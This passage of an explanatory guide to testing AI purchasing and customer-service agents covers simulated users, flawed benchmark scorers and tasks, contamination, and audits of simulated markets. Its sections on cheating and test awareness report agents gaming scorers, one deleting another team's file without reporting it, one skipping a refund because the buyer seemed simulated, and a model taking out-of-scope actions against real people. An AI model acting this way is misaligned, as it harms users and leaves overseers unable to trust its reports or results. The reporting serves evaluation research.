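GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, for a similarity score of 47.6. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity score of 6.7. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index. Different batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

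For example, in one retail task a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and a postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In general, the simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong than the human participants did. The evidence on complaints is weaker, because the software counted angry or accusing words anywhere in a conversation without checking whether the agent had made a mistake.

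Cooperative customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, when most of the general-purpose models played the customer. It succeeded less often with four models whose developers had trained them to imitate users or write like people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the complex instructions.

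Simulated customers also rated the agent too favourably. After each conversation, people and models filled in the same questionnaire. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A company that surveys simulated customers would therefore overestimate how satisfied real customers are, even if the simulated customers were roughly right about task completion.

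### A realistic customer can still give the wrong success rate

The index is a poor guide for testers who mainly want to predict success rates, because five of its six parts measure something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between different batches of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with a calibration error of 17.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore the better choice for estimating how often GPT-5.2 would succeed, although GPT-5.1 was better for studying how customers talk.

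Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same split when they reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With a plain simulated user, the agent's success rate was off by 9 points when GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer and by 21 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. One method of writing personas made GPT 5.4 Mini's conversations much harder for an AI judge to tell from human ones, but raised the error in the success rate from 9 to 22 points. Their own method, which learns personas from real conversations, reduced Gemini's error to 12 points but didn't reduce GPT 5.4 Mini's.

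Simple instructions to act more like a person can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. None of the prompts tested made the simulated sessions hard for a classifier to recognise.

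Some newer models do better on particular behaviours. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines how users respond when an assistant challenges something they have said. People push back more after a challenge. One GPT model playing the user changed its behaviour far less than people did and tended to repeat its request, while another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to people. This would matter to our company if its agent questions unusual orders, such as 40 toner cartridges for one printer, because testing with a simulated employee who never argues would hide some of the friction that feature causes.

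### Do the two human studies disagree?

Two studies found that simulated users make agents look too strong on average. Success rates with simulated users were about 5 points too high in Seshadri and colleagues' study and up to 14 points too high in the larger study by Zhou and colleagues, who call simulated users an "easy mode". The studies differ on the hardest tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak. They base that conclusion on three tasks, which they chose because the agent had failed them five times in a row.

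The larger study reduces this problem by grouping tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulated customers, so one unlucky set of runs has little effect on a task's group. The studies also used different agents and mixes of tasks, so the difference between 45.2% and 63.6% is not evidence that their participants differed.

Seshadri and colleagues found evidence that simulated customers are easier to deal with when they examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend most of the time correcting the agent's mistakes and might never work on helping confused customers.

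Real customers could be even harder for agents to serve. The participants in both studies were playing a role and had no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which, according to an AI judge, the participant hadn't followed the role or made a reasonable effort. That makes sense for a controlled comparison, but a real shop has to serve careless customers too. Both studies also rely on τ-bench's automatic scoring, which has its own defects.

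### What simulated users are still good for

Zhou and colleagues defend the use of simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A company can run hundreds of conversations overnight after every change to its agent, which it couldn't do with people.

Comparing two agents using simulated customers is sound only if an overly cooperative customer helps both about equally. The human studies don't test this. Each had people talk to only one agent, so they can't show whether people and simulated users would rank two agents in the same order. A more capable agent might gain less from a customer who volunteers everything, because it would have asked the right questions anyway. The two agents would then look more alike than they are.

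A tester can at least check whether the simulated customer does what the test requires. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as the customer on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. For each task, another model wrote a list of criteria from the customer's private instructions, such as not giving an account number before the agent asks. A conversation counts as faithful only if the customer meets every criterion. The best customer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was faithful in 86.4% of conversations and the worst, GPT-5.4-mini, in 59.9%.

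The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated customer. But in 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had broken at least one of its own instructions, so misbehavior often couldn't be detected from the score. The most common fault was giving information too early, which lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. In successful conversations, it meant the agent needed about one fewer tool call. An agent could pass such a test without showing that it can find an account for a customer who gives only a name.

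A model can follow its instructions, such as waiting for every question, and still be unrealistic because it is more polite and patient than any shopper. People would probably do poorly on this test, given how often participants in the smaller human study caused a failure. The measure is useful for finding broken conversations, but the judge's grades call for some caution because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. Each model also played each task only once. In 54 telecom conversations, the customer failed to take a required action, and 23 of these still met every criterion.

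### Can a model stand in for a particular shopper?

Some companies hope to simulate individual customers. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for products such as a monitor or a hiking jacket. Each person first answered a long questionnaire about their background, personality and shopping habits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then used the answers to act as that person's "digital twin" and did the same tasks on Amazon.

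The twins sent about as many messages as the people (2.1 per session against 1.9), but they chose the same product in only one session in 80 (1.3%). They clicked on more recommendations and took different routes through the site, with a similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people complained about poor suggestions, for example when Rufus got their gender wrong, while the twins rarely mentioned frustration.

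The study also reports a score of 0.9 out of 1 for how well the twins matched people's decisions to buy or not, but all the participants bought something, so a twin that always bought would have had a perfect score. The 1.3% is hard to interpret because we don't know how often people would match their own earlier choice. Amazon sells a great many monitors, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to shop for the same thing twice. The study gives a company little reason to trust a twin's choice of product, but a twin may still be useful for finding places where a customer would get stuck.

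### A procedure for checking simulated customers

Our company could test its purchasing agent with simulated employees who ask for supplies, answer the agent's questions and change their minds. Before relying on the results, it should take these steps:

1. Read about 50 conversations and count the errors by the simulated employee. Report errors that made the task impossible separately, because the agent couldn't have passed those runs.

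2. Repeat the test with at least three user models from different developers, and publish each result as well as the average. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks, found that pairs with complementary habits covered more of the range of human behaviour. The extra cost can be modest. At the prices in UserProxyBench, playing the customer in 375 conversations cost between about $2 and $69, depending on the model, although the company would also pay for the agent's side each time.

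3. Have employees do a sample of the same tasks with the same agent. The sample should include each kind of order and both easy and hard tasks, and the runs that determine which tasks are hard shouldn't count in the comparison. If the company is choosing between two agents, people need to try both.

4. Report the difference between people and simulated users for each kind of order and each group of employees, and say which rate is higher. Small samples limit what this can reveal. With 100 conversations per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a gap like the one between the two dialect groups could go unnoticed.

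5. Compare two halves of the human sample with each other. If the halves differ by 8 points, a difference of 8 points between people and the simulation is no evidence of a fault in the simulation.

Suppose the agent gets 96% of plain reorders right with simulated employees and 94% with real ones. For orders with an ambiguous part number, the rates are 85% and 62%. If the two kinds of order are equally common, the averages are 90.5% and 78%. The company could use the simulation to test changes to how the agent handles plain reorders, but it should test any change to how it handles ambiguous orders with its own staff. The results with real employees can also help correct the simulated rates, provided the sample resembles the orders the agent will receive.

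## Checking the scorer, the tasks and whether the agent notices the test

Both studies with human customers relied on τ-bench's own scoring. Even with a realistic customer, an agent's score can be wrong because the scorer grades the result incorrectly, the task contains a mistake, or the agent behaves differently in a test.

### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers in the airline tasks ask for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. The empty-response agent passed 6% of the retail tasks.

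Refusing a forbidden request is part of the job, so this doesn't make every published airline score 38 points too high. But if an agent passes 60% of the airline tasks, including all of the 38% that require no change, it has passed only 22 of every 62 tasks that do require one, or 35%. A tester should therefore report scores for the two kinds of task separately.

The paper turns such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose two main criteria are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, half of them about software engineering, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported their results.

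### Three kinds of scorer

| Check | What it compares | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The cart or database at the end with the correct one | Fails an agent that reached another acceptable result |
| Each step | The agent's searches and other actions with the expected ones | Penalises a reasonable route that the tester didn't foresee |
| Language-model judge | The conversation with written criteria | Passes a reply that doesn't do the task |

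*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a check that was too strict. One τ-bench airline task accepted only a booking with no checked bags, although the policy also allowed three free bags. A check of the final state can also be too lenient. If it looks only at the toner order, it will miss a second order that nobody asked for, so the checklist recommends also comparing parts of the database that the agent should have left alone. The judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted empty replies on tasks that had no valid answer.

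Two judges can also apply different standards. In *Iterating Toward Better Search*, Duraj, Yetukuri and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions for grading 2,011 simulated shopping conversations at eBay on four scales from 1 to 5. The two models differed by two or more points on 30% of the conversations, and their scores for the helpfulness of the assistant's chat matched only 13% of the time. Gemini gave 41.7% of the conversations full marks on all four scales, but only 4.8% got full marks from both judges.

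These gaps alone don't invalidate a comparison, since each judge may be equally strict with every system. The judges' different results for two assistant designs are more worrying. One design kept the shopper's recent queries as they were, and the other used an extra model call to work out the shopper's intent. With Gemini as the judge, the simpler design won 23.2% of the head-to-head comparisons and lost 15.2%. With Claude, it won 27.3% and lost 26.3%. Gemini's margin is about 160 conversations, far more than chance would produce, but Claude's is about 20, which could easily be chance. Duraj and colleagues conclude that the simpler design wins under both judges. A team that had used only Claude could reasonably have called the quality equal and chosen the simpler design for its speed.

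The disagreement between Gemini and Claude as graders has been attributed to Gemini giving higher scores for informative explanations and Claude for progress towards a purchase. A narrow question such as "Did the agent state the delivery charge before it ordered?" is easier to grade consistently than a broad one such as "Was the agent helpful?"

### Looking things up instead of asking a judge

A tester can answer many of these narrower questions from the store's records. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, built a mock store with 10,000 products to do this. Before each conversation, the software sets the cart the customer wants and a schedule for when each item comes up. Afterwards, it replays the agent's actions to reconstruct the cart at every step.

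It then calculates two scores:

```
precision = wanted items in the cart / all items in the cart
recall    = wanted items in the cart / all items the customer wanted
```

Suppose an employee wants two toner cartridges and one stapler, and the agent buys two cartridges and three staplers. Recall is 3/3 = 100% because the agent bought everything requested, but precision is 3/5 = 60% because it also bought two extra staplers. A pass/fail score would not distinguish this order from one that left out the stapler.

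The schedule prevents a common error in step-by-step scoring. If the customer first mentions the stapler in the ninth message, a search after the second message shouldn't lose points for not finding one. A scorer often can't tell from the conversation alone whether the agent should have found an item by a given step, and can never tell from the final cart.

The software also breaks the agent's replies into separate claims. It checks claimed actions, such as "I've added the stapler", against the log, and prices and stock against the catalogue. A language model judges only product-feature claims and questions of language, such as whether a reply addressed the request.

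The scoring and the tasks still have weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer, predicts which actions the agent should take, and is the main judge. Its predictions feed into the score for tool use. Every product the customer wants is in stock, so the trials don't test whether an agent buys nothing when the right product is unavailable. The strictest measure requires the exact target cart, so an equally good stapler from another brand counts as a mistake.

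### Mistakes in the tasks

Even a perfect scorer gives the wrong result if the answer key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. In one task, a customer had a delayed flight but didn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. They estimated that such errors limited airline scores to about 70% and retail scores to about 92%. The instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail ones.

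Correcting the airline tasks changed the ranking of the three models they tested:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose nearly 34 points, from last place to first. The original scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain a rise that large.

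Other corrected versions of τ-bench followed. A Princeton University leaderboard dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The best accuracy is 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In 2026, τ³-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, incorporated fixes from outside audits. Future AGI's *Tau-Bench Explained* puts the number of fixes at more than 75 and notes that the original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. Outside customer service, Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work at a command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%. If a vendor quotes a τ-bench score, our company should ask which version it comes from.

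Correcting the answer key doesn't fix the scoring rule, however. The right outcome in the certificate task is now an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing will pass if the scorer checks only the database.

Our company can find such faults in its own tasks by comparing the results of several strong agents. If they all fail the same task, it may just be hard, but if they all reach the same "wrong" result, the answer key is probably at fault. The tester can also have a person or a script carry out the expected solution and see whether it passes.

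Ambiguous tasks tend to produce erratic results. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. An agent that picks a card at random will pass half the time and has a 0.4% chance (0.5^8) of passing eight runs in a row, so a flaw in the task makes the agent look unreliable.

A sudden drop in every agent's score suggests that the environment has changed. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. A company that tests its agent on suppliers' live sites will face the same problem.

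### Tasks the agent has already seen

An agent can also score too well because the tasks or their answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The tasks in WebShop and τ-bench have been public for years, so current models may have seen them. Answers can also leak through the scaffold. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed an agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks.

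The usual sign of contamination is a sharp drop in score on freshly written tasks. Suppose an agent gets 88% of a benchmark's public tasks right and 70% of new ones written in the same way. The new tasks might be harder, so the tester also needs to run a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If that model scores 50% on both sets, the new tasks are probably no harder, and the 18-point drop suggests the newer agent was trained on the public ones.

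Private tasks avoid the problem but prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. *Every Benchmark is Broken* suggests that benchmarks keep both a public and a private set. Our company can draw private tasks from its past orders, as long as it doesn't give them to the vendor before the test.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

Some agents satisfy the scorer without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. For example, if a scorer checks only that an order form contains a confirmation number, an agent could make one up.

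In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

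The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model, but a low average doesn't rule out a serious weakness. An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. The average would then understate the risk for a company whose orders resemble that scenario.

Broken tasks can also raise cheating rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as minimums because it may have missed some cases. It also found persistent cheating on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. An agent that cheats when it can't succeed is still a problem for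 a company, because real tasks can be impossible too, such as when suppliers run out of stock.

### Agents that suspect a test

Many models now consider whether a situation is real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary work, since a model that considers the same possibility during most real requests may behave the same way in tests and in real use.

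An agent that suspects it is being tested may follow the spending limit more carefully than it would in real use, because it expects someone to examine its conduct. The test would then understate the rate of violations.

Noticing the test could also make an agent behave worse. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In a talk titled *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), he described a run in which Anthropic's Claude Fable considered not refunding a buyer whose item was faulty. It reasoned that the buyer was only simulated, so no one would be hurt. If the agent would have refunded a real customer, the test overstates the problem.

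That explanation is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent can mistake real people for simulated ones. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

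Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic has used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but reported little about whether those choices became better or worse.

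To find out whether suspecting a test changes an agent's behaviour, a tester can run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If violations are rarer in the obvious version, the agent probably behaves better when it suspects a test, and if they are more common, it probably behaves worse. If there is no difference, the tester should check whether the agent recognised both versions as tests. Simply comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it doesn't could mislead, because a scenario with an obvious temptation to cheat may cause both the suspicion and the cheating.

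Andon Labs has tried to make the realistic version more convincing by copying a real business, including the agent's history there, and simulating only what happens next. Petersson says this greatly reduced signs that agents recognised the simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked an agent in a copy of the company's San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, it said it was running "a very real store". But an agent's answer is weak evidence of what it would do, so the comparison of behaviour is still necessary.

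### The order of the checks

Our company should start by running three trivial agents, which cost almost nothing. One does nothing, another always buys the first search result, and a third replies with all the product data it can retrieve. If the second agent passes 30% of the tasks, we should report that figure next to the real agent's score.

The next step is to read a sample of logs from both passed and failed runs, and the logs for every task that all the strong agents failed, looking for shortcuts, violations and remarks about being tested. Actions that change something, such as placing an order, are a good place to start. Cuadron and colleagues found that these made up only 14 to 18% of steps in τ-bench, but that errors in them were strongly associated with failure. This is partly because τ-bench scores the final database, but unwanted changes would also cost our company money.

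After that, someone who hasn't seen the automatic scores should grade a sample by hand. The company can then correct the overall rate:

```
corrected rate = reported rate × (1 − share of passes that were wrong)
               + (1 − reported rate) × share of failures that were right
```

Suppose the scorer gives an agent a success rate of 80%, and the company regrades 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures. It finds that five of the passes should have been failures and ten of the failures should have been passes. The corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76%. A company comparing two agents should do this for each, because the scorer may be wrong more often about one of them.

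The last step is to vary the signs that the agent is being tested, because comparing the results is useful only if the scorer can detect violations. The company could give the agent orders of about $300 in two versions. One has a customer called "Test User" and a supplier with no order history, and the other has realistic names and a copy of past orders. Suppose the agent splits the order to get around the $200 limit in 2% of runs in the first version and 6% in the second. The company should then plan for a rate of at least 6%, since the agent may have suspected a test in some of the realistic runs too.

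## Separating a real effect from noise and from the test setup

Suppose our company wants to know whether its purchasing agent makes fewer wrong orders when it must state the full cost before paying. The company runs a simulated market with and without this rule, and wrong orders fall from 12% to 8%. The rule may have caused the drop, but so may chance or a new order form that the company introduced with it. Zhu and Chang got a similarly encouraging result in their simulated hotel market, but most of it disappeared when they audited it.

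### A hotel market with two rules

In this market, a buyer's agent books a room from a seller's agent. Each buyer's profile sets how much the buyer values features such as breakfast, a view or late checkout, which features are essential, and what the buyer could get elsewhere. The seller asks questions for two rounds and then makes an offer. The two rules bar the seller from asking about the buyer's budget or alternatives and from forcing optional extras into the basic package.

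For each completed booking, the software calculates

```
buyer's surplus = value of features − price − value of the outside option
seller's profit = price − cost of features
welfare         = value of features − cost of features − value of the outside option
```

The price cancels out of welfare, so a rule can change welfare only by changing which bookings happen or which features they include.

Zhu and Chang used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the same model playing buyer and seller. They ran 30 buyer profiles once with the rules and once without. The rules raised average welfare by 87.4 units with the smallest model, 35.0 with the middle one and 28.8 with the largest.

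### The offer format had changed too

Without the rules, the seller offered one package at one price, and the buyer took it or left it. With the rules, the seller listed a basic package and optional extras, and the software picked the combination that was best for the buyer. That format could help by itself, because a buyer who dislikes one expensive extra can decline it without losing the room. Zhu and Chang therefore reran the market with the same format and choice procedure in every condition:

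| Model size (parameters) | Original gain | Gain with the same format | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 87.4 | 7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | 35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | 28.8 | 23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

This sensitivity to the scaffold is clearest for the smallest model, whose gain shrank by 92%. For the largest model, the difference of five units could easily be chance. Only the middle model's loss is distinguishable from zero in the rerun. Zhu and Chang don't conclude from it that the rules do harm, because the direction of the effect differs between models and each buyer had only one run per condition.

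Changing the message format can also favour buyers with some models and sellers with others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations with nine models. When they allowed only numerical offers and no free text, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini on both sides, but results for two of the three Gemini models shifted in the sellers' favour. Because the effect varies by model, testers can't correct for a change in format between two conditions by subtracting a fixed amount.

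The remaining gain was for the largest hotel model, where the two rules together raised welfare by 23.8 units even though each alone slightly lowered it, by 3.5 and 8.4 units. The rules might reinforce each other, but about three quarters of the gain came from a rise in completed bookings from 77% to 90%. With 30 buyers, that is an increase from 23 bookings to 27, a difference small enough that it could easily reverse in another run.

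### Why the largest effects shrink

Zhu and Chang next picked the four buyers who had gained the most with the largest model. Their gains were 251, 191, 270 and 204 units, an average of 229. These add up to 916, which is more than the total gain of all 30 buyers (30 × 23.8 = 714). The average gain under the rules therefore came entirely from these four, and welfare for the other 26 fell by about 8 units each on average.

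The researchers then ran each buyer three more times with the rules and three without. The average effects for the four buyers were 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135.0, for an overall average of 37.6.

Much of this fall is probably regression to the mean, which also distorted the comparison between simulated and human customers in τ-bench. The interval for the largest model implies that single-run effects vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 80 units. With that much variation, the top four of 30 buyers would average about 124 units even if the rules did nothing. Replacing only those four buyers' values with the new ones and recalculating the average for all 30 would also be wrong, because the buyers with the worst results would probably improve in new runs too. The tester has to rerun all 30 buyers or choose which ones to rerun before seeing any results.

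Zhu and Chang give a 95% interval of −34.2 to 109.3 for the new average. They computed it by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing four buyers from the original four, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and measuring how much the average varies. With so few buyers, bootstrapping tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The standard t formula gives a wider interval, about −105 to 181.

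They also ran a test that is easy to check by hand. If the rules had no effect, each buyer's difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. With four buyers, there are 16 possible combinations of signs, and eight of them give an average at least as far from zero as 37.6. A result this large would therefore occur half the time by chance.

Differences between repeated runs of the same buyer under the same conditions accounted for 49.9% of the variation, while the presence or absence of the rules accounted for 4.9%. These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's output less random than usual. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found similar instability in 60,000 runs of coding agents. An agent's single-run benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even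 at a temperature of zero, so lowering the temperature does not remove the need to repeat the test.

### Twelve runs of four buyers are not twelve buyers

Three runs of four buyers, with and without the rules, produce twelve comparisons. Like Visa's three attempts at each shopping scenario, they provide less information than the same number of runs with different buyers would. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes variation from one task to another from variation between repeated runs of one task. More repetitions reduce only the second kind. For the hotel market, the uncertainty of the average effect is

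```
standard error = √( B²/n + R²/(n × k) )
```

where n is the number of buyers, k the number of runs per buyer in each condition, B how much the true effect varies between buyers, and R how much the measured effect of one buyer varies between runs. Suppose that B is 80 and R is 60:

| Design | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 buyers, 3 runs each | 12 | 43.6 |
| 4 buyers, 100 runs each | 400 | 40.1 |
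| 12 buyers, 1 run each | 12 | 28.9 |

A tester who treats the first design as the last will greatly understate the uncertainty. Zhu and Chang instead average each buyer's runs and count each buyer once. The table also shows that new buyers usually add more information than new runs, although a tester needs at least two runs per buyer to measure the noise. The hotel study would have needed about 90 buyers instead of 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 23.8 units, assuming effects varied as much among the added buyers as among the original 30.

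The same applies to our company's orders. Fifty runs of one toner order are good evidence about that order, but they can't show whether the full-cost rule helps with furniture orders, where delivery charges are larger.

### Does the simulated seller pursue profit?

The two hotel rules are a defence against sellers who exploit what they know about a buyer. They can't prove their worth against a seller that doesn't try to make money, which is why it matters that the seller earned less when told to press harder for profit. Zhu and Chang compared three instructions, using the largest model:

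| Instruction to the seller | Profit per conversation | Seller's share of the surplus | Questions aimed at extracting money, in six conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the platform | 25.8 | 29% | 1 |
| Ordinary self-interest | 57.5 | 56% | 1 |
| Press harder for profit | 33.8 | 37% | 5 |

Until someone shows that the model follows its incentives, the market may not contain the behaviour that the rules are supposed to prevent.

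Other simulations have passed this check. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of DeepSeek agents set prices for competing products. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would have charged $1.92. The researchers told some agents to count only the current round's profit and others to give future profit nearly as much weight. Over ten runs each, the short-sighted pairs averaged $1.47 and the patient pairs $1.80, with standard deviations of one and three cents. Economic theory predicts this difference, because a seller benefits from not undercutting its rival only if it values profit in later rounds. Since the agents responded to this incentive, Keppo and colleagues had a firmer basis for testing what weakens collusion. For example, pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to $1.62.

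### Scripted sellers as controls

Zhu and Chang ran their two scripted sellers, which are simple programs, with 60 buyer profiles. One picks the most profitable offer. The other, when no rule stops it, forces up to two features into the package that cost more than they are worth to the buyer. Adding both rules gave buyers the same average gain but affected the sellers very differently:

| Scripted seller | Buyers | Sellers | Welfare |
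|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The buyers' gain is the same because the rules led both programs to the same bookings. Without the rules, the profit-maximising seller took all of the buyers' surplus but sold every buyer the efficient package, so welfare was already at its maximum and the rules could only lower it. For example, a breakfast that costs the hotel $8 and is worth $20 to the guest adds $12 to welfare. If the seller can't find out what the guest would pay and charges $25, the guest declines and the $12 is lost. With the wasteful seller, the rules can raise welfare. A guest who no longer has to take a $15 view worth only $5 to them saves $10.

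Scripted agents serve as a positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If welfare hadn't risen when the rules stopped the wasteful seller, the scoring would have been faulty. Our company could cheaply build a similar control with a scripted supplier that always adds a delivery charge at the last step. If the full-cost rule doesn't reduce overspending even with that supplier, the test probably can't detect the rule's benefit anywhere.

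### The four checks

Zhu and Chang turn the audit into four conditions that a simulated market should meet before anyone uses it to judge a rule:

1. The agents respond to their stated incentives. A seller with a stronger reason to seek profit should earn more, or at least act in a way that would normally earn more.
2. Only the intended rule varies. The message format, decision code, number of rounds and treatment of errors stay the same in every condition.
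3. The effect exceeds run-to-run variation, with repeated runs of one buyer counted as one buyer.
4. The results cover all parties. They include completed deals, buyers' surplus, sellers' profit and welfare, so that a transfer can't pass for a gain.

If a test is known to violate either of the first two conditions, its conclusion about the rule is invalid, however many runs support it. The original hotel result is invalid because the format changed along with the rules. If there is too little evidence to tell, the result is inconclusive. The corrected version is inconclusive because it has too few runs and an unverified seller, although it meets the fourth condition.

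An inconclusive result doesn't show that there is no effect. With four buyers who varied as much as these did, the rerun had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 181 units. It would usually have missed a real gain of 50 units. To claim that a rule makes no practical difference, the tester has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. Suppose our company decides that a change of less than one percentage point in wrong orders doesn't matter. An interval from −0.4 to 0.6 points would support the claim that the full-cost rule has no useful effect. An interval from −9 to 1 would not, although it also includes zero.

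The audit is itself a small study of one invented market. The researchers used compressed versions of the Qwen2.5 models, which are old. Using one model on both sides may also have made the bargaining gentler than between different models. In 43 of the 60 profiles, the buyer's outside option had a negative value, so almost any offer was easy to accept. Two rounds of questions also gave the seller little chance to exploit what it learned. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how such rules would work with current agents. Its warnings about formats, repetitions and selection apply to any model because they concern the design of the test.

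### Small changes of wording in pricing experiments

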